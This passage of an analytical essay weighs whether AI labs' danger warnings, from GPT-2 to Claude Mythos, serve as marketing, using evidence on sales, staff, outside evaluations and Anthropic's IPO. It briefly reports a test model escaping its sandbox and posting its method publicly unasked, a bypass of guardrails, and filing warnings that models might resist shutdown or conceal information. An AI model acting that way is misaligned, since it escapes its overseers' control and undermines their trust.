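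| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The small gap between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

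Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the original concern about GPT-2 overblown. That is probably right, but the absence of obvious harm doesn't prove it, because an effective precaution would have had the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* provides better evidence. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published a full-size model, but a well-funded propagandist could presumably have built one too, and there was little sign that anyone had.

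OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so any gain had to be in attention, recruits or funding. Its February and November posts both end by inviting readers who are excited about such models to apply for jobs. OpenAI evidently expected the posts to reach people it wanted to hire, but the invitations don't prove that it publicised the model's risks to attract them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic made a much more specific claim. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws.

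Anthropic described three discoveries of flaws, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in the core of Linux.

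For many of the flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had them in April. OpenAI had nothing like this in 2019. The hashes make it risky for Anthropic to invent flaws, because it would look bad if the company never published the details behind a hash. But readers can't tell from a hash how serious a flaw is, or how many weak findings Anthropic left out.

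Anthropic also had an anecdote, which Understanding AI retells. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, was eating a sandwich in a park when an early version of Mythos emailed him to say that it had escaped from its test environment. Researchers had told it to try to escape and to message him. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had told it to do. The full story makes clear which part the researchers requested, unlike OpenAI's account of the TaskRabbit test.

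Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic was therefore offering the model for sale from the start, to a small group of customers including some of the richest companies in the world.

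### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own results within about a week. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment.

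In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the 32-step attack could be luck, but the first success on the industrial network makes that less likely.

Sceptics replied that Mythos was an ordinary step forward. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that it scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. He called this "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap".

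Newport and AISI can both be right, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If an attack requires a model to get 32 steps right, and its chance of success is the same at each step, its chance of completing the attack is that probability raised to the 32nd power.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |

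Real models can retry a failed step, so the numbers are only an illustration. They show how a model that scores slightly higher on a benchmark can complete attacks that its predecessor almost never completed.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the results as support for Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities. They support it only partly, because AISI mostly measured how well Mythos could break into practice systems, while Anthropic's boldest claim was about unknown flaws in widely used software.

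The evidence hardest to reconcile with that bolder claim comes from *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet. According to ProPakistani's *New Test Shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the "Greatest Marketing Stunt Ever"* (2026), Mythos scanned the code and found one confirmed flaw, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that it did significantly better than earlier AI tools, and he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". In a longer extract on the link site bubbles.town, he says he signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited for weeks, and was then offered the option of having someone else involved instead.

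Stenberg is a credible source because he knows curl better than anyone and had no obvious reason to want Mythos to fail. But curl is only one project, and other AI tools had already checked it, so the easier flaws may have been gone. Anthropic picked its three examples from thousands, so they may make Mythos look better than it is. A fair test would run Mythos and its rivals on the same code and count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of projects searched, so readers cannot tell whether OpenBSD or curl is more typical.

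Two other sceptics compared Mythos with rival models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, objected that Mythos was tested with a layer of protection called sandboxing switched off, which made its job easier than in real life, and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what it did. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said that many smaller models were just as capable. Marcus conceded that the smaller models had worked on a simplified version of the problem. This matters a good deal, because spotting a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Schneier's claim is also hard to reconcile with AISI's results, in which no other model finished the 32-step attack.

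So Anthropic was not lying when it said the model had this capability, though it may well have made it sound more alarming than the evidence justified. The warning could still have been marketing, because a seller with a powerful product has every reason to describe it accurately. AISI's confirmation helped Anthropic more than anything it could write about itself. If anything, the outside tests made the warning more useful commercially, as well as more useful to the people defending computer networks.

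### Caution or a shortage of computing power

Some sceptics accepted that Mythos was powerful but suspected that Anthropic restricted it because the company didn't have enough computers to serve it to everyone. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that this accusation grew louder through the spring as Anthropic's services became less reliable. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety.

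The best evidence for the sceptics came from a draft blog post about Mythos that Anthropic accidentally made public and which The Information quoted. In it, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient" before any general release. The cost of serving Mythos was reason enough to delay its release, regardless of its ability to attack web browsers.

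A shortage would also make the restriction a weaker costly signal. Romero (2026) argued in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that a company that leaves "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason. If Anthropic could not have served the extra customers, it could not have earned much of that money anyway.

The June release fits both explanations. On the 9th, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails, to the public. The guardrails block risky requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing the model now because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic may also have found more computing power in those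 two months, or made the model cheaper to run.

Later versions make it easier to test whether a shortage of computers explains the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they should cost about the same to run. Yet Anthropic sells Fable widely and offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, so a shortage of computers cannot explain why it restricts Mythos now. The price has also dropped to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge in April, which is consistent with the draft's point that the first version was too expensive to serve widely. I think the danger in the spring was real enough to justify restricting the model, and the cost of running it probably made the decision easier.

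Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reported in October that Amodei had listed a four-month delay to Mythos among Anthropic's safety decisions. Fable was released only two months after the April announcement. But according to a Chinese report on Amodei's post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he was counting from February, when Anthropic had already trained a model of this class. If the model was too expensive to sell widely for part of that time, the delay cost Anthropic less than four months of sales.

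Marcus saw the release of Fable as proof of a routine. In Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*|

One commentator summed up the pattern of AI labs' danger warnings as "Scare, hype, release", and pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The overlap is suggestive, but people who worried about misuse in 2019 may well still worry about it in 2026. The pattern has also not been very frequent. Understanding AI describes Mythos as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a lab delayed for fear of disrupting society.

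Marcus also leaves out that Anthropic had announced its plan in April. It said it wanted customers to eventually be able to use models of this class at scale, but that it needed better safeguards first. Two months may not have been enough to develop them, since someone soon found a way round Fable's guardrails and the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the model for a time.

Ben Thompson takes a position between the two camps in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He sympathises with the cynics, but thinks Fable is impressive enough to justify the cautious roll-out. He thinks Anthropic's staff believe their own safety arguments, and that those arguments keep leading to decisions that suit the business. With Fable, for example, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from business customers to whom it had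 promised no retention. It said it needed the data to catch attempts to get round the guardrails and would not train on it. Thompson suspects Anthropic will eventually train on it because the data is so valuable.

OpenAI made a similar announcement about hacking in September 2026, when it placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category for cyber danger under its Preparedness Framework and released the model in stages. When two rivals have both issued such warnings, the warnings do little to show customers which company is ahead. The labs' own scores don't settle that question either. Anthropic's comparison table lists scores of 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one hacking test, but according to a note, each lab's models faced different tasks.

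### Whether the warning itself sells

A warning works as advertising only if it raises demand more than the same facts would have without the warning. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, but the company was already growing very fast and would probably have become more valuable anyway.

Anthropic's revenue was already growing quickly before it announced Mythos. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who observed that annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later. That news came out the day before the Mythos announcement. Revenue was growing by about 50 per cent a month, so another month at that rate would have added $15 billion without any warning about danger. A comparison of Anthropic's sales in March and May would therefore show a large increase that could not be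 credited to Mythos.

Another problem with counting sign-ups is that most customers could not buy Mythos. Any benefit in the spring would have had to come from sales of Anthropic's other models or from requests for access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, which suggests that many wanted the model. They may have wanted it because it found flaws in their software, or because they feared that attackers would soon have something similar, and only the second reason depends on the warning.

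The GPT-2 case has the same difficulty. Howard's acquaintances were amazed, but they had seen or heard about the model's writing as well as OpenAI's fears about it. A simple experiment could separate the two influences. Researchers would show three groups the same test results. They would tell the first group that the company was withholding the model because it was dangerous, tell the second that access was limited because the company was short of computers, and give the third no reason to think that access was limited. Everyone would then estimate how capable the model was and what they would pay for it. If the first two groups gave equally high answers, scarcity would explain the model's appeal. If only the first group did, the critics would have good evidence that danger warnings make a product more attractive to buyers.

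Warnings can also backfire. PRmoment notes that a company that builds its story around control has more to lose when its control fails, and cites reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic investigated. Amodei acknowledged, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in August, that some people have urged Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign instead. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause. He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He has an obvious interest in that answer. His critics on this point believe that fear drives customers away, which is the opposite of Olson's view.

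## Whether a safety reputation wins customers and staff

A warning could bring in business through trust as well as fear, since a customer may conclude that a company so open about its products' dangers must be a careful supplier. Safety positioning means presenting a company to customers, investors, staff or governments as the careful one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, and that a lapse in safety could therefore hurt it disproportionately.

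By writing "may" and "could", Anthropic commits itself to very little. Investors can't learn from this wording how many customers chose Claude because its maker seemed careful, or whether Anthropic has tried to find out. Lawyers draft risk factors this way because a confident claim that proves false can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. So the company has told investors that its caution might either win or lose customers.

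### How caution could turn into sales

A safety reputation can win customers because businesses cannot easily measure how often a model will fail. An insurer that wants a model to read claims can try it on a few hundred old ones, but that won't show how often the model will leak a customer's records or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a document. The insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that such a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses. Instead, it looks at what the lab publishes about its safety work, such as the policies and assessments that Anthropic (2025) describes on its Transparency Hub. The insurer assumes that a lab that tests its models for deception and for help with making biological weapons has probably dealt with more ordinary problems too.

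An insurer's security and compliance staff have to approve the purchase of an AI model. They can use a lab's published tests to answer some of their questions and to defend their decision if something goes wrong later. Once they have approved one lab, switching to another would mean a second review, so the insurer keeps buying from the first and adopts its newer models as they come out.

The argument that a safety reputation wins customers is weakest where it assumes that a lab which worries about catastrophes will also be good at protecting its customers. An insurer buying a model, for example, mainly wants it to be safe for the insurer, while much of what labs publish is about whether the model is safe for everyone else. These two kinds of safety can conflict.

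Safety and commercial interests conflicted over Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule for Mythos and Fable. Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers complained, and OpenAI offered zero retention to eligible buyers of its most advanced models.

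In November, Anthropic let business customers store their data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Its software still scans the data periodically for signs of an attack and alerts Anthropic if it finds any, but Anthropic cannot read the data. Metz reports that Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. A careful supplier ought to appeal most to these customers, and they wanted Anthropic to catch attackers without holding their data.

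A safety reputation can also stand in for testing only when buyers cannot test the model themselves, and the biggest buyers can. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can therefore see what American businesses spend on AI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses on Ramp. Most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1 per cent spend a median of about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. A software company that spends this much can run its own trials. A dentist's office has more reason to rely on reputation, but its choice hardly affects Anthropic's revenue.

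In its S-1, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for sales to businesses, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) recounts. People try Claude, like it and press their employers to adopt it, so the process starts with someone who has judged the product directly. A safety reputation could still help by attracting those users or by reassuring the compliance officer who has to approve the request.

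Evidence on whether approved suppliers keep their customers is mixed. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's net revenue retention was 140 per cent, meaning that customers who spent $100 one year would spend $140 the next. Anthropic had not yet published the data needed to check this estimate. Retention could also be high simply because customers found more uses for a good model.

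Buyers don't seem tied to one lab, though. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI. So at least 28.6 per cent paid both, which is half of those buying AI. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian adds that companies are finding it easier to switch between models and that customers have the advantage in contract negotiations. A good reputation might get Anthropic approved as a second supplier without persuading customers to drop the first.

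### What surveys and spending data can show

Even a careful survey of buyers may overstate how much safety matters to them, because a manager may prefer to tell a researcher that the company chose a responsible supplier than that it chose the cheapest. The survey would need to ask the people who chose the supplier to rank safety against performance and price, and to say what they meant by safety.

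The headline figures from large surveys of AI in business tend to describe use and savings, and they don't explain why a company bought Claude instead of ChatGPT. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 per cent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The other evidence in the Axios article is about price. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and the chief executive of one company called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential".

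The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gave Anthropic 32 per cent of enterprise use, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent, without naming a source. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic that gains if people think Anthropic is winning. They may still be accurate, but they measure how much customers used Claude and are not direct evidence of why.

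Ramp's figures have the advantage of recording payments instead of survey answers. But they count a business as a customer if it paid a lab anything during the month, so a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one spending millions. The sample includes only Ramp's clients, who may not be representative of American businesses. Ramp and Anthropic also share investors, including Coatue and GIC, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

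Kharazian's writing doesn't seem intended to protect those investors. When his data first showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, he also published reasons to be pessimistic about Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). His autumn series drew attention to stalled spending just before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp rose from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, while OpenAI's ended the year where it started, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Anthropic had the stronger reputation for safety, but it also had the stronger reputation for writing software, so its faster growth may not be due to its safety reputation.

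### Safety or software

Coding helps separate the two explanations because buyers can more easily judge the product themselves. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and quickly compare Claude with a rival on the same task. Hidden security flaws are harder to spot, so trust still has some value. But if Anthropic earns most of its revenue from coding, the customers who provide that revenue can check much of what they are buying.

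Much of Anthropic's rise seems to come from coding. The Tech Portal put Claude's share of the coding market at 42 per cent, ten points above its overall share, and credited Anthropic's rise to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending on Ramp that Kharazian could assign to a department. In 2025, two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, according to Freedom Bunker. The companies that make these tools resell access to models, and they would lose users quickly if they picked a worse model because of its developer's reputation.

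The timing of adoption supports the same explanation. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Kharazian linked that year's rapid growth in adoption to a large improvement in what models could do, and the later pause to the fading of that effect. Amodei told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that build its models into their own products. The article concluded that Anthropic's success would depend on the strength of its technology.

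The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of that prediction, as Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 per cent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to rivals, saying that people disliked three recent versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also blamed the data-retention rule, a safety measure that, on his account, was driving customers away when Anthropic's reputation should have been protecting it.

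OpenAI did well in the same quarter, even though it had announced a pause over safety in August. It said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 per cent and the part from enterprises doubled, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI published these figures while it was trying to raise money. If they are roughly right, a public safety problem did not stop businesses from buying a model they wanted.

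Customers also care about price. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so many developers were evidently willing to pay more for Claude. They may have been paying for better code, a supplier they trusted or both, but the spending figures don't show which.

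A comparison between industries might show whether a safety reputation wins business customers. If it does, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI should be larger among hospitals, banks and law firms than among software companies, after adjusting for how much coding each does. The Tech Portal mentions that Claude attracted clients in "compliance-heavy sectors", which fits this prediction, but gives no separate figures for them. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes new filters by industry and company size, so someone with access to the data could make this comparison.

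For now, Anthropic's growth owes more to its models' coding ability than to its reputation for safety. That reputation may have decided some close contests for customers, particularly in regulated industries. It may also matter more as AI companies sell less to programmers and more to people who can't judge the output. Customer support rose from 0.8 per cent of classified spending on Ramp in June to 13.3 per cent in October. But Kharazian expects such work to go to cheap, fast models, which would make price a stronger influence than trust.

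### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the US government created something close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects one company but not a similar one. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force other military contractors to drop Claude too. OpenAI took over a deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

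Consumers reacted within a day. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday, while ChatGPT's fell 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, according to Republic World's *ChatGPT Fallout* (2026). Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), the original source of much of the data, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from Friday to Saturday. On 2 March, Claude had about 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT 124,000, according to Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff*.

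Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, but most of its rise came earlier. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) reported that the app ranked 131st at the end of January and spent much of February in the top 20. Claude was sixth when the dispute reached a crisis point. 9to5Mac later described its time at the top as brief.

The subscription figures have the same problem. According to Newsmax's *Claude Tops ChatGPT in Apple App Store* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said in early March that free users had increased by over 60 per cent since the beginning of January and that paid subscribers had more than doubled over the same period. Those figures include nearly two months of growth before the government's order. By 7 March, Anthropic's product chief was reporting more than a million sign-ups a day, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's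 Clash With Pentagon Boosts Claude's Popularity, Overtakes ChatGPT On App Stores* (2026). He didn't say how many of those people went on to pay.

Ramp's figures allow a comparison of business customers over a longer period. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) gives the October figures, and its *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) gives the December and January figures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports the April shares and the change since March, from which the March shares can be calculated.

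| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Ramp later changed its method, which raised its October 2025 figure for OpenAI from 35.8 to 40.6 per cent, so its newer figures are not comparable with those in this table.

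Anthropic's share grew by about 1.7 percentage points a month between October and January, and growth was speeding up, with a gain of 2.8 points in January. The average pace would have taken it to 24.7 per cent in April, and January's pace to 27.9 per cent. The actual figure was 34.4 per cent, which is 9.7 points above the first projection and 6.5 above the second. The dispute cannot account for all of even the smaller gap, because almost all of February came before the government's order. Kharazian also describes spending by engineering teams early in 2026 as "hypergrowth". The dispute may have won Anthropic a few per cent of American businesses, or almost none, but it clearly didn't drive them away in large numbers.

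OpenAI is a poor control group because its own deal with the Pentagon angered people, who could uninstall ChatGPT in protest whatever they thought of Anthropic. Some users probably also wanted to side with a company that Trump had attacked as a "Radical Left AI company" (quoted in Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Users could act on either motive without believing that Claude was safer to use.

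The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The deal was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. If a subscription costs $20 a month, about 830,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year would replace it. The wider losses are harder to estimate. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the government's actions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

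Anthropic also lost its position inside the military. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned because so many systems relied on the model. It turned to Google, xAI and OpenAI instead, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said in March that he wanted a reliable partner, "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle". The firm limits that made Anthropic seem unreliable to Michael might make it seem reliable to a bank.

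The dispute is limited evidence about self-disclosure because it concerned a use Anthropic refused to sell, not a risk it revealed in its model. Users can admire the refusal without learning anything new about the model, such as how often Claude makes mistakes. Refusals are also easier to believe than disclosures, because the rejected customer can confirm them. The government confirmed this one by punishing Anthropic for it, whereas outsiders can rarely check what a lab has left out of a system card.

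Anthropic's refusal included an admission about its product. Amodei said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Business Standard's *Pentagon row bolsters Anthropic reputation but flags AI military readiness* reported. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed about the limits but was unimpressed by the timing. She said Amodei "caused this mess", because Anthropic had exaggerated the technology's abilities more than any other company.

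Consumers moved from one chatbot to another, probably to reward Anthropic for the stand it took or to punish OpenAI for the deal it signed. If they had been responding to the admission, they might have trusted every chatbot a little less, including Claude. A better test of disclosure would be a month in which one lab published an embarrassing finding about its own model while it was not in a dispute with a president.

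### Recruitment and retention

A safety reputation may matter more to staff than to customers. Good AI researchers can usually choose between several labs that pay extremely well, so a lab's purpose can decide which one they join. Researchers also see what happens inside the company, so they are harder to persuade with publicity.

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks people's careers, found that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were also about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

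The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fits the idea that staff value safety, but the tiny gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind fits it only if people regard those two as about equally careful. The figures on moves between labs also need adjusting, because a fast-growing company will take in more people than it loses even if nobody cares about its values, and because OpenAI had more engineers to lose.

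Money is the largest complication. Anthropic was worth $61 billion when Big Technology profiled Amodei in July 2025. Less than a year later investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). Shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth nearly $1.6 million at the second, before dilution from new shares. Anyone would hesitate to leave, including people with no interest in safety. SignalFire's figures predate that rise, so they are better evidence about motives than newer figures would be.

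Resignations can be more informative, because people sometimes explain them. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI's reputation for neglecting safety helped Anthropic recruit him. Anthropic had also gained from similar discontent when a group of OpenAI researchers left to found it.

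Anthropic's safety reputation did not stop one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, from quitting in September 2026. He warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported. A colleague publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10 per cent. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested, meaning he did not yet fully own them. Giving up money made his warning more believable than the same warning from someone who had stayed.

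The resignation shows a drawback of recruiting people who take these dangers seriously, though one departure from a large company can't show that Anthropic is bad at keeping staff. Such people are the most likely to leave publicly when they think the company has stopped taking the dangers seriously. A researcher who joined for the salary would have less reason to resign over safety, and journalists would have less reason to report it. The S-1's warning that a lapse could hurt Anthropic disproportionately may therefore apply even more to its staff than to its customers. One test would be to compare departures among safety researchers in the months before and after a lab weakened one of its commitments, and count how many gave up unvested shares to leave.

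## How investors have treated disclosed risk

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, about three weeks after publishing a prospectus with 93 pages of risks. The share price doesn't show whether the danger attracted investors or they bought in spite of it, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with a blander prospectus. Reports of what buyers were thinking in the weeks before the sale are more useful, and they are mostly about revenue.

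### The flotation

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given investors (Anthropic, 2026). It sold 956 million new shares and existing holders sold another 24 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The previous record holder, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in June. SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026). Anthropic's banks have a similar option.

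At $83 a share, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Its "fully diluted" value, which includes shares that staff and others can still claim through stock options and similar awards, was about $1.5 trillion. Buyers had been discussing a higher valuation a few weeks earlier, and The Paypers (2026) traced how their estimates fell.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
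| Early October | Buyers await Anthropic's latest results | Up to $2tn (expected) |
| After 14 October | Anthropic reports slower growth to investors | $1.4tn–$1.5tn (expected) |
| After 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 index falls 6.4% in a day | $1.2tn–$1.3tn, or $1.1tn for some (expected) |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price at $83 | $1.1tn, or $1.5tn fully diluted |
| 19 November | First day of trading closes at $97.17 | $1.3tn, or $1.8tn fully diluted |

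The Paypers doesn't specify whether buyers' November estimates were fully diluted values or counted only existing shares. The final price was above the estimates in the first case and at the bottom of their range in the second.

The October fall was due to a third-quarter slowdown in revenue growth, which had disappointed some of the investors at the October meeting, according to The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown*. The November fall happened during a market-wide slide. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) linked the weakness in technology shares after the midterm elections partly to fears that the new Congress would crack down on the industry.

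Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, between those two falls, but the date is a poor test of how investors reacted to the warnings because Reuters had seen a draft in September. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, which carries Reuters' account, describes a draft of roughly 300 pages. Nearly a third of it was about risk, more than twice the space given to describing the business. It already included the phrase about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that appeared in the filed version, and warnings that models might "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information". Investors who followed the news therefore knew the gist of the warnings by early October, when some of them still thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. The warnings evidently hadn't frightened them off, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted anybody.

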